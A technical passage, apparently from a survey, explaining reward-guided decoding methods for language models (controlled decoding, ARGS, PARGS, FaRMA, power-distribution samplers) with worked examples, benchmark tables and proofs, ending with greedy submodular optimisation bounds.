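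Much of the explanation is that these tasks are pass-or-fail. The mean value is then p, and the soft value rises whenever p does, so both scores rank the possible next tokens in the same order. The tree's reversal can't happen here because it depended on a sure but mediocre reward of 0.1, and a pass-or-fail test gives no intermediate rewards. Always taking the token with the highest exact mean value is certain to pass such a test if the base model has any chance of passing. Some token always keeps p at least as high as it was, so p starts above zero and never falls. It must end at 1, because a finished response has a p of either 0 or 1.

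The two rules can change the odds between tokens by very different amounts. Suppose one token leads to a pass with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5. At β = 0.1, the mean-value rule multiplies the odds in favour of the better token by exp(4), about 55, while the soft-value rule multiplies them by 1.8. When success is rare, the soft-value rule has the larger effect. For probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, it multiplies the odds by 9.6, and the mean-value rule multiplies them by 1.09. Llama 3 8B solves most GSM8K problems unaided, so many of its prefixes probably resemble the 0.9 and 0.5 case, where the mean-value rule changes the odds far more than the target distribution requires. That would explain the larger KL divergences. It would also make the rule more sensitive to scorer errors, because an error of 0.1 in the estimated probability of passing changes the odds by a factor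 of 2.7.

Such mistakes probably matter more in these experiments than the choice between the two values. When Llama 3 8B answers each GSM8K problem eight times, its most common answer is right on 85.8% of the problems, so it must have a fair chance of solving each of roughly that many. Exact soft-value steering at β = 0.1 would solve a problem 99.9% of the time even if the base model solved it only once in 20 attempts. It should therefore score at least in the mid-80s, but the learned version scored 78.4%. Estimation error is the most likely reason, though shortcuts such as scoring only the 20 most probable tokens may also contribute.

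Zhou and colleagues' tests of individual design choices support the same conclusion. On GSM8K validation problems, replacing squared error with a loss suited to pass-or-fail outcomes raised the score by 0.9 points, and a second round of data collection raised it by 1.2. Both gains exceed the 0.6-point difference between the two steering methods on the test set.

They also found that as β shrank, the mean-value rule eventually did worse than the unsteered model. This couldn't happen with exact mean values, so the scorer's errors are again the likely cause. A scorer trained only on the base model's responses has had little training on prefixes like those that strong steering produces. The drop on MATH with Llama 3, from 25.4 to 24.9, amounts to two or three problems and could be due to chance.

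These results provide little evidence about graded rewards, such as scores from a reward model for chat. With such rewards, a dull but safe reply could correspond to the left branch, and a bolder opening that usually fails could correspond to the right. *PITA* (2025), which learns from preferences between responses, uses Zhou and colleagues' formula for the soft value.

### Averaging over a better model's continuations

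The mean value underrates a prefix when the base model tends to continue it poorly. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore take a better model, already fine-tuned for the reward, and score each token by the average reward when this model writes the rest of the response. They also start from the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities. In effect, the method is controlled decoding with the fine-tuned model as its base.

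Starting from a fine-tuned model can make a large difference. Suppose a fine-tuned model gets each of the 30 two-way choices right 90% of the time, so the whole response is correct 4% of the time. After a correct first choice, the model's mean value is 0.047, which is enough to affect the odds at β = 0.04. Steering the model by its own exact mean values at that β would raise its success rate to about 83%. With the original base model, the same rule succeeded once in 21 million attempts.

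Chakraborty and colleagues bound the gap between the best possible average reward and the reward their method earns. Let β be the penalty used in fine-tuning and α the penalty used in steering. If y* is the best response, the gap is at most

β · log( 1 / π_ref(y*) ) − α · (KL divergence of the steered model from the fine-tuned one)

The first term comes from assuming that the fine-tuned model maximises the KL-regularised objective exactly. A model that always wrote y* would incur a penalty of β · log(1/π_ref(y*)), so the fine-tuned model's average reward can't be more than that amount below the reward of y*. The second term is the guaranteed gain from steering a model by its own mean value.

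The assumption about fine-tuning is strong because it supposes that the fine-tuned model already equals the target distribution π*, which steering was meant to produce. The common training methods that Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested fell well short of that optimum. The first term also tends to grow with response length, since long responses have small probabilities. The second term is more reliable because it holds for any starting model.

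Both terms assume exact averages, but the implementation scores each token from a single sample. At each step, it takes ten candidate tokens, has the fine-tuned model write one full continuation of each, and uses that continuation's reward as the token's score. Chakraborty and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't cover the resulting sampling error. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, since a 200-token response requires 2,000 continuations. If the available model was fine-tuned for a different reward, Chakraborty and colleagues reweight each continuation by how much more or less likely it would be under a model tuned for the intended reward.

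In tests on three datasets, GPT-4 rated the method's responses at least as good as those of the fine-tuned model alone in 70% to 77% of comparisons, and at least as good as those of controlled decoding in 65% to 67%. The controlled decoding baseline was an approximate version with no trained scorer, because the original code was unavailable.

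## Scoring unfinished text with a reward model for finished text

Training a separate scorer on the base model's continuations takes extra work. A developer often already has a reward model trained on comparisons of finished responses, and that model will return a number for half a response too. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, steer with that number directly. At each step, their method takes the k tokens that the base model finds most probable, appends each to the prefix, runs the reward model on the result and computes

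score(z) = log π_ref(z | prefix) + w · r(prefix, z)

The greedy version keeps the top-scoring token. Apart from a temperature setting, the sampling version is the same rule as before, with w = 1/β and an ordinary reward model in place of a value function.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS mainly on HH, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons of chatbot replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. They steered LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning it on the preferred replies. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, greedy ARGS raised average reward by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding, though that percentage depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. GPT-4 rated the ARGS reply at least as good on 64.33% of 300 prompts. On a second dataset, ARGS matched the average reward of PPO fine-tuning (5.98 against 5.88). Khanov and colleagues reported that ARGS increased generation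 time by a factor of 1.9 for a 2.7-billion-parameter model.

Average reward rose with w up to a point, then fell. This is odd because a larger w gives more weight to the same reward model that grades the result. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high w favours short-term rewards. More precisely, a prefix's score doesn't necessarily predict the score of the finished response.

### What the training leaves open

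The training loss contains only the scores of finished responses, so two reward models that agree on every finished response have the same loss, however much they disagree about partial responses. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model that minimises the loss may assign any value to a partial response. They write the score of a response as a sum of rewards for its tokens, and training fixes the sum but not how it is divided among the tokens.

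In the earlier two-letter example, AB has a reward of 2, BA and BB have 1, and AA has 0. Here are three reward models that all score the finished responses perfectly, each used for steering at β = 1:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of prefix A | 1.43 | 0 | −3 |
| Score of prefix B | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Probability of opening with A | 61% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Probability of writing AB | 53% | 44% | 0.2% |

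Model 1 happens to score prefixes by their soft values, so steering with it reproduces the target distribution. Model 3 gives a lower score to the prefix that leads to the best response, so steering with it almost never produces that response. Comparing finished responses cannot distinguish the three models.

Model 2 follows an example from Rashid and colleagues in which all unfinished text scores zero, so steering affects only the last token. With 30 two-way choices, the base model would have to get the first 29 right without steering.

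The theorem is about the loss, though, and a real network can't assign arbitrary scores to unfinished text. It applies patterns learned from whole responses, so it probably scores half a sentence as if it were a complete but abrupt reply. Such scores could still be informative, and the gains from ARGS suggest that they often are.

Rashid and colleagues also checked a full-response reward model against people. They took 40 pairs of human-written summaries, left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the others to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. Leaving out ties, the reward model's preferences matched theirs 80% of the time on whole summaries and 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the cut ones, which is no better than chance. With only ten pairs at each length, these figures are very rough, and people may also be poor judges of a quarter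 of a summary.

### Training on partial responses

To remedy this, Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on prefixes as well. They cut both responses in a human comparison to the same length and apply the usual comparison loss to the resulting prefixes.

Nobody judged the prefixes themselves, so each prefix gets the label of its full response. This label will often be wrong for a particular pair, since a good answer can begin badly. But according to their Lemma 2, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefix scores equals the log odds that a response in the dataset starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second.

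The lemma also requires the log odds of prefix A over prefix B and of B over C to add up to the log odds of A over C, because each prefix gets a single number. Win rates averaged over many continuations don't generally satisfy this.

The method, called PARGS, samples the next token with probability proportional to π_ref(z | prefix) · exp(r(prefix, z)/β). Rashid and colleagues relate this rule to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard fine-tuning procedure, whose ideal result is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. Suppose every response had to stop after i tokens and r scored whatever was there. The optimum would be

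π_i(prefix) ∝ π_ref(prefix) · exp( r(prefix)/β )

with a separate policy for each length i. Now divide π_i at the prefix that includes z by π_{i−1} at the prefix without it. The base-model factors leave π_ref(z | prefix), and the reward factors leave exp([r(prefix, z) − r(prefix)]/β). Since r(prefix) is the same for every candidate z, normalisation removes it, and what remains is the PARGS rule. The next-token distribution is therefore proportional to a ratio of two RLHF policies.

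If π_{i−1} were the distribution of the first i − 1 tokens of texts drawn from π_i, this ratio would be an ordinary conditional probability, and multiplying the ratios across steps would give a single whole-response policy. This requires exp(r(prefix)/β) to be proportional to the base model's average of exp(r(prefix, z)/β) over next tokens z, with the same constant for all prefixes of a given length. Apart from the constant, this is the recursion that defines the soft value. Learning scores from win rates doesn't ensure that they satisfy this condition, so the rule generally doesn't match any single one of these RLHF policies.

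The proof doesn't depend on how r was trained, so it applies equally to the sampling version of ARGS. It therefore can't show that partial-response training brings the steered model closer to the target distribution. Rashid and colleagues also argue that none of the policies for different lengths is necessarily better than the others. This is hard to accept when the reward is defined on the finished response, because only the full-length policy is π*.

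What PARGS does maximise, at each prefix, is the tokenwise objective of controlled decoding with r(prefix, z) in place of the mean value, as though the response ended right there. Over a whole response, the rule samples from the target distribution of an altered reward:

r(y) + sum over the unfinished prefixes of y of [ r(prefix) − L(prefix) ]

where L(prefix) is β times the logarithm of the base model's average of exp(r(prefix, z)/β). Each bracket is zero if the scores are soft values. With Model 3 from the table, the altered reward is −2.43 for AB and 3 for BA, so steering pursues the wrong response very effectively.

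### How PARGS performed

Rashid and colleagues compared the average rewards of responses to 100 prompts per task, as scored by a separate full-response reward model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts with GPT2-large, dialogue on the HH dataset with Llama-2-7b, and following general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset with Zephyr-7B. DPO fine-tunes a model directly on preference pairs.

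| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, sampled | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – | – |

PARGS clearly beat ARGS on summaries, where GPT-4 preferred its output in 73% of comparisons. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PARGS in 49% of comparisons and called 11% ties, so the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.46). In English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4. A greedy version of PARGS raised it from 31.7 to 33.2, but the margins of error were about 3.5 points.

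ARGS did much better than the base model on summaries, even though its prefix scores have no guarantee. Best-of-10, which never scores unfinished text, led by a wide margin on dialogue and instructions, but it requires nine extra generations per response. PARGS scores ten candidates per token, which adds 4.3 times the base model's computation with GPT2-large but 0.47 times with Llama-2-7b, because in that case the reward model is about 20 times smaller than the model it steers.

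### Scoring every next token at once

A year later, largely the same group criticised its own remedy. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) construct a dataset with three comparisons. The best response and two poor ones start with prefix A, while a decent response starts with prefix B. The best response beats the decent one, which beats both poor ones. Prefix A therefore wins one comparison in three, and PARGS scores it log 2, or about 0.69, below prefix B. This ranking depends on how often each kind of continuation appears in the data. They raise the same objection to scorers trained on base-model continuations, with an example much like the earlier tree.

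They conclude that a value function should depend only on the reward, not on the base model. That is right if the goal is the single best response, but wrong for the KL-regularised objective, because the soft value is by definition an average over the base model's continuations.

Their alternative, FaRMA, aims at the best value. Training alternates between two losses. One is the usual comparison loss on finished responses. The other takes prefixes of preferred responses and penalises the squared difference

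[ V(prefix) − max over z of V(prefix, z) ]²

If this difference is zero everywhere, each prefix has the same score as its best possible completion. Finding the maximum with an ordinary reward model would take one run for every token in the vocabulary. FaRMA instead has the output layer of a language model, so a single run on the prefix scores all possible next tokens, which also makes steering faster.

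Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, no prefix scores higher than a prefix of the best response. In practice, the maximum covers tokens that the base model would never write and that may never appear in the training data.

Best values guarantee a top-scoring response only under greedy choice, but FaRMA adds its scores to the base model's log-probabilities and samples. Sampling this way can lower the average reward, because a best value ignores how unlikely the good continuation is. Suppose the base model starts a response with "left" or "right" with equal probability. Responses that start with "left" always score 0.5, while those that start with "right" score 1 once in a thousand times under the base model and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.2, sampling with exact best values chooses "right" 92% of the time, but only 13% of those responses score 1. The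 average reward is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the unsteered model.

The measured results were still good. The steered models were Llama-3.2-1B for summaries, Pythia-2.8B for HH dialogue and Zephyr-7B for UltraFeedback. A separate reward model again scored the outputs. The minutes are totals for 100 summaries or 50 responses on the other tasks. CARDS is a rival method that calls the reward model less than once per token.

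| Method | Summaries | Minutes | Dialogue | Minutes | Instructions | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 | −1.62 | 5 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 | – | – |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 | −1.35 | 48 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 | −1.01 | 50 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 | −1.20 | 11 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 | – | – |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 | −1.22 | 5 |
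| PPO | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 | – | – |

FaRMA is clearly faster, needing about 107 model runs per summary compared with about 640 to 660 for ARGS, PARGS or controlled decoding. The evidence that it achieves higher reward is weaker. Standard errors are mostly between 0.12 and 0.3, so only its lead over PARGS on summaries is large by comparison, and PARGS scored higher on UltraFeedback. FaRMA changes both the training target and the architecture, so the comparison doesn't show which helped.

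The older methods did worse in a newer test by some of the same researchers. Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, steered a small Llama model on grammar correction. ARGS and PARGS averaged rewards of 2.98 and 2.96, no better than the unsteered model's 3.02, while FaRMA reached 3.53. GPT-5 preferred FaRMA's corrections to the unsteered model's 64% of the time, which is useful support because the rewards came from the project's own reward model.

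### When a prefix score is a valid guide

For greedy choice, a prefix score only needs to rank the possible next tokens in the same order as the relevant value function. All the candidates at a step extend the same prefix by one token, so a bias that shifts their scores equally doesn't change the ranking. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a scorer with this kind of bias for unfinished runs of coding agents. Its scores rose with the length of the run, so they predicted success poorly, but they were still suitable for comparing candidates of equal length.

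To get the highest single reward, the scores should rank candidates by best value, though strictly they only need to put the right candidate first. Sampling from π* requires more than the right order, because the gaps between scores must equal the gaps between soft values. Doubling every gap has the same effect as steering with half the β.

Adding the base model's log-probability to the reward, as greedy ARGS does, makes the size of the reward gaps between tokens matter as well as their order. Even if the reward model correctly scores the better token higher, a small gap can be outweighed by the base model's higher probability for the other token.

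The value of unfinished text also depends on who or what will finish it. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), when a search commits to one prefix and returns one completion drawn from it, the ideal score for the prefix is the expected utility of that completion. PARGS learns its win rates from the responses in a preference dataset, so its scores reflect how the writers of those responses would have continued, and a steered model may continue quite differently.

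## Sharpening each token versus sharpening the whole response

Scoring unfinished text with a reward meant for finished text causes problems even when the reward needs no training. The simplest such reward is the base model's log-probability, r(y) = log π_ref(y), and in small cases we can calculate every quantity by hand.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that choosing likely responses can improve results. They drew 50 responses per prompt from each of seven models on six tasks and kept the one with the highest log-probability. This often beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. On competition mathematics, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave its correct responses noticeably higher probabilities than its incorrect ones.

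With this reward, the target distribution is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( log π_ref(y) / β ) = π_ref(y)^α, where α = 1 + 1/β

This is the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole response to the power α and renormalises once, over all responses. Setting β = 1 gives α = 2, and β = 1/3 gives α = 4, a common value in experiments.

### The factor that temperature leaves out

Low-temperature sampling applies the same power to each token. It draws the next token z with probability proportional to π_ref(z | prefix)^α and renormalises at every step. The temperature is 1/α. This costs almost nothing extra, and Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe the belief that it samples from the power distribution as a common misconception. They write the weight that each method gives to a token z as a sum over everything that could follow:

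low temperature: ( Σ π_ref(prefix, z, continuation) )^α

power distribution: Σ π_ref(prefix, z, continuation)^α

Karan and Du call sharpening each token an exponent of sums and sharpening the whole response a sum of exponents. Many continuations that are each unlikely can together give a token a large weight when each token is sharpened, but they count for little when the whole response is sharpened.

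Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, isolate the difference as a single factor:

π_α(z | prefix) ∝ π_ref(z | prefix)^α · ζ(prefix, z)

where π_α is the power distribution and ζ is the sum of π_ref(continuation | prefix, z)^α over all continuations. If only one continuation is possible, ζ is 1. If there are N equally likely ones, it is N^(1−α). The factor is therefore small when the model is unsure how the text goes on.

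This factor is the future part of the soft value. Putting r = log π_ref into the earlier formula gives

V(prefix, z) = log π_ref(prefix, z) + β log ζ(prefix, z)

The first term is the log-probability of the text so far, and the second accounts for the rest of the response. Low-temperature sampling drops the second term, so it effectively scores unfinished text with the reward, as ARGS does with a trained reward model. Low-temperature sampling and sharpening the whole response give the same next-token probabilities wherever ζ is the same for every candidate token, which is always true at the last token.

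Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, give an example with two tokens, a and b. The base model opens with a 60% of the time. After a, it writes another a with probability 0.9. After b, it writes a or b with equal probability. With α = 2:

| Response | Base model | Power distribution | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.54 | 0.777 | 0.684 |
| ab | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
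| ba | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| bb | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| Starting with b | 0.40 | 0.213 | 0.308 |

At the first token, low-temperature sampling gives a a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and b a weight of 0.4² = 0.16. It leaves out the factors 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for a and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for b. Multiplying by these factors changes the weights to 0.295 and 0.08, which gives b a probability of 0.213. The error is modest in this example, where low-temperature sampling has a regret of 0.02 in the KL-regularised objective, compared with 0.17 for the unsteered model.

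Low-temperature sampling and the power distribution can also rank choices in opposite orders. In an example by Ji and colleagues, a model asked for 2 + 2 starts by planning with probability 0.4 and by guessing with probability 0.6. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time, and guessing 55%. With low-temperature sampling at α = 4, the model plans only 16.5% of the time and is right 74% of the time, barely above the base model's 71%. With the power distribution at the same α, it plans more often than it guesses and is right 86% of the time.

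A sampling method that is closer to the power distribution is not necessarily more accurate. In the previous example, the right answer had a single dominant path, but the wrong answer can have it instead. Suppose a right answer has probability 0.8, split evenly over ten phrasings, and a wrong answer has one phrasing with probability 0.2. At α = 4, the power distribution gives the wrong answer about 80% of the time, while low-temperature sampling gives the right answer 99.6% of the time if the first token settles which answer follows.

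### When greedy decoding finds the most likely response

As α grows, low-temperature sampling turns into greedy decoding, while the power distribution puts all its probability on the most likely response. If some response y* has more than half of the total probability, greedy decoding finds it, so the two coincide.

To see why, suppose greedy decoding has followed y* up to some prefix. The probability of the next token of y* is the probability of the prefix extended by that token, divided by the probability of the current prefix. The extended prefix is at least as probable as y*, which has probability above one half, and the denominator is at most 1. The next token of y* therefore has probability above one half, and greedy decoding chooses it. The same argument applies at every step, starting from the empty response. In the example above, aa has probability 0.54, so greedy decoding must find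 it.

The guarantee disappears below one half. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (January 2026), Fu, Wang and colleagues give a counterexample for any probability p* under that threshold. The best response starts with a token of probability p*, but another possible first token has a slightly higher probability, p* + ε. Greedy decoding takes the more likely token and can't go back. For instance, suppose the best response's first token has probability 0.4 and leads to a single response, while the other token has probability 0.45 and leads to two equally likely responses. Greedy decoding then produces a response of probability 0.225, while the best response has probability 0.4. Splitting the other token's probability among more responses can make greedy decoding's response arbitrarily unlikely relative to the best one.

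Fu and colleagues state the result for probabilities of at most one half, but at exactly one half a trap token can only tie. They also say a model below the threshold is certain to produce low-quality text under greedy decoding, but the construction shows only that this can happen. Greedy decoding often succeeds with much less than half of the probability.

A weaker condition can be checked after greedy decoding. Any other response first differs from the greedy one at some token, and it can't be more probable than its prefix ending in that token. If the greedy response is more probable than every such prefix, it is the most likely response. For example, if p(a) = 0.7 and p(a | a) = 0.6, aa has a probability of only 0.42, but it is still the most likely response because the prefixes that differ from it have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28. Finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the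 worst case, as Huang and colleagues note, so no efficient procedure covers every case unless P = NP.

### How training concentrates the distribution

Long responses almost never meet the one-half condition. Karan and Du found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, averages 600 tokens per answer on MATH500, the 500 competition problems used earlier. For a 600-token response to have half of the total probability, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be above 99.88%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured an average next-token entropy of about 0.29 along this model's own answers. That is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between 1.3 equally likely tokens, a number called the branching factor. Over 600 tokens, it corresponds to about 10^75 equally likely responses.

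Further training narrows the distribution of a model's responses. Karan and Du compared the original model with a version trained by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that here rewards correct final answers. The trained model's responses clustered tightly among those most likely under the original model. When Ji and colleagues drew eight responses to each of 100 problems, 83.3% of the GRPO model's answers were duplicates, compared with 58.3% for low-temperature sampling from the original model.

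Lowering the temperature therefore helps a tuned model much less than it helps a base model. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that a temperature of 1/4 raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 from 39.0% to 63.1%, but raised that of the instruction-tuned version only from 73.1% to 75.4%. With DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a model already trained on verified answers, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured no gain, and Ji and colleagues measured a drop from 49.2% to 41.2%.

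For a tuned model, greedy decoding probably stays closer to what the model would usually write, and it less often has to choose between tokens with similar probabilities, which a trap requires. Short answers may well meet the one-half condition, but an answer of several hundred tokens meets it only if the model is nearly certain of almost every token. A concentrated distribution can also put most of its probability on a wrong answer.

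### Samplers for the power distribution

Three methods try to supply the missing factor without training anything.

Karan and Du use a Markov chain to revise a draft repeatedly. Their method extends the response by 192 tokens at a time and attempts ten revisions after each extension. In each attempt, it picks a random position, rewrites everything from there on, and accepts or rejects the new version according to a ratio of probabilities. With unlimited revisions, the accepted drafts would follow the power distribution. Because the method changes earlier tokens, it isn't strictly stepwise steering. It generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

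Ji and colleagues still generate token by token, but estimate ζ directly. ζ is the average of π_ref(continuation | prefix, z)^(α−1) over continuations sampled from the base model, so they can estimate it by sampling. Their method, Scalable Power Sampling, takes the eight most probable candidates, samples eight continuations of limited length for each, and reweights the candidates. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it took 0.22 minutes per problem, versus 2.5 minutes for the Markov chain.

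*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo, which grows many candidates in parallel and periodically replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. The method uses 64 candidates and draws each token at temperature 1/α. After each draw, it multiplies the candidate's weight by the sum of π_ref(v | prefix)^α over all tokens v, where the prefix excludes the new token. This sum is close to 1 when the model puts most of its probability on one token and smaller when it spreads probability over many. Azizi and colleagues prove that, among all ways of drawing the next token based only on the prefix, using temperature 1/α makes these multipliers vary least.

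In the two-token example, the corrections at the second token are 0.82 after a and 0.5 after b, exactly the missing factors. But they are available only after the first token has been chosen, so the method can apply them only by discarding candidates that already contain a first token. With the candidates run in parallel, the method took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long per MATH500 problem as ordinary sampling, while the Markov chain took 16 to 28 times as long.

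The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved, with α = 4 for the samplers. Best-of-64 keeps the response with the highest log-probability, and majority vote takes the most common final answer among 16 responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 69.0 |
| Best-of-64 | 67.0 | 71.4 |
| Majority vote | 67.0 | 78.9 |
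| Markov chain | 70.6 | 74.8 |
| Scalable Power Sampling | 70.8 | 75.8 |
| Power-SMC | 71.5 | 76.1 |
| GRPO training | 74.0 | 78.5 |

Low temperature alone accounts for 60% to 77% of each sampler's gain. The three samplers differ by at most 1.3 points, too little on 500 problems to rank them. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the majority vote beat all three. A vote adds up the different routes to an answer, whereas the power distribution gives an answer less weight when its probability is split among many routes.

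GRPO was trained on MATH problems, which favors it in this comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks, Karan and Du's Markov chain scored 62.2% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 56.1% for GRPO. HumanEval results depend heavily on the test set-up, though. Karan and Du's largest gain was 51.9 points, with Phi-3.5-mini, which scored 21.3% without steering. Azizi and colleagues measured 51.8% for the same unsteered model, and the Markov chain added only 11 points in their tests.

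### Whether the samplers reach their target

All three methods are exact only with unlimited computation. In October 2026, Talwar and colleagues reported that none of them gets close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation.

These methods run into trouble because they raise the probabilities of long texts to a power, which magnifies the differences between them. If two continuations differ by 10 in log-probability, their weights at α = 4 differ by a factor of exp(40) before any correction for how they were drawn. In the Markov chain, acceptance came to depend almost entirely on which draft was more likely, so the chain moved towards likelier text and then got stuck. In Scalable Power Sampling, the most likely sampled continuation dominates each average, so the method effectively picks the candidate with the best single continuation. With Power-SMC, the effective number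 of candidates fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final candidates shared only six distinct prefixes. On one MATH500 problem, the log-probabilities of Power-SMC's responses hardly changed between α = 1.5 and α = 4, though the power distribution would have shifted.

If the samplers work by searching for likely text, a plain search should perform as well. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 candidates in parallel at low temperature. Every 64 tokens, they kept the four most likely and duplicated them. The table compares this search on MATH500 with two ordinary forms of best-of-N and a model fine-tuned towards the power distribution.

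| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-N, total log-probability | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-N, average per token | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Search with duplication | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned towards the power distribution | – | 78.4 | 43.6 |

The plain search came within a point of Power-SMC for every model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower than Power-SMC, but best-of-N with average log-probability slightly beat Power-SMC.

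The reported accuracy gains are therefore real, but they are poor evidence that sampling from the power distribution causes them. Earlier results fit this reading. Karan and Du found that accuracy barely changed once α was above 2. Azizi and colleagues drew up to 16 responses per problem and found that their method and the Markov chain solved almost the same share of problems at every number of draws. They took this to confirm that both sample from the same distribution, but two searches for likely text could match just as closely.

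The fine-tuned model tests the target more directly. It gave the best results for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, including 41.0% on GPQA against 35.9% for ordinary sampling, but helped Phi-3.5-mini little. With the untuned Qwen model, training collapsed into very short responses. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, and raising that probability to the power α magnifies the difference. Ten tokens at probability 0.8 each are 18 times as likely as a hundred tokens at 0.95, and at α = 4 the ratio becomes about 100,000. According to Talwar and colleagues, the samplers avoided this collapse because they did not converge. The fine-tuned model is also only an approximation, since its training loss measures the distance from the power distribution only up to an unknown constant.

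Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had more success with training on the output of a sequential Monte Carlo sampler. With one low-temperature response per problem, their trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 79.75% of a 200-problem sample of MATH500, averaged over three training runs, compared with 70.1% before training. To correct for length, their sampler adjusts the weights of candidates that finish early, so that stopping early gives no advantage. In a smaller model trained with α = 4, the next-token probabilities sharpened by an exponent of only about 2, rather than the nominal 4.

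## Diminishing returns in sets and sequences

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely response because its first token may rule that response out. The 63% guarantee mentioned earlier comes from a classical theorem of combinatorial optimisation, which bounds how much greedy choice can lose when returns diminish. The theorem applies to searching for the highest reward, not to sampling from π*. It is easiest to prove for sets, where order doesn't matter.

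### Greedy choice from a set

Suppose we may choose K items from a collection, and f(S) is the value of the chosen set S, with nothing chosen worth 0. The function f is monotone if adding an item never lowers the value. It is submodular if an item adds at least as much to a set A as to any larger set B that contains A:

f(A ∪ {j}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {j}) − f(B)

*Submodular Optimization Problems and Greedy Strategies* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of sensors that each cover a circle of ground. A new sensor adds less area when existing ones already cover part of its circle.

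Greedy choice repeatedly takes the item with the largest gain. Suppose we may pick two of three items, which cover the points {1,2,3,4}, {1,2,5} and {3,4,6}. Greedy choice starts with {1,2,3,4}. Either remaining item then adds one point, for a total of 5. The best pair is the other two items, which cover all 6.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that for a monotone submodular function, greedy choice always reaches at least

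1 − (1 − 1/K)^K

of the best value. This is 75% for two picks, 70% for three and 65% for ten. As K grows it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, but never below it.

To prove this, let O be the best set of K items and G_i the greedy set after i picks. Adding G_i to O can't lower its value, so f(O) is at most f(G_i ∪ O). Now build up G_i ∪ O by starting from G_i and adding the items of O one at a time. By submodularity, each item adds no more than it would if we added it to G_i directly, and the next greedy pick adds at least as much as that. With K items in O,

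f(O) − f(G_i) ≤ K · [ f(G_{i+1}) − f(G_i) ]

Each pick therefore closes at least 1/K of the remaining gap to the best value, so after K picks at most (1 − 1/K)^K of the original gap is left. In the coverage example, the gap starts at 6. The first pick must close at least 3 and closes 4. The second must close at least half of the remaining 2, and it closes exactly 1.

If the empty set has a value other than 0, the same guarantee applies to the gain over the empty set. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change this gain, which avoids the earlier problem with reward models whose zero point is arbitrary.

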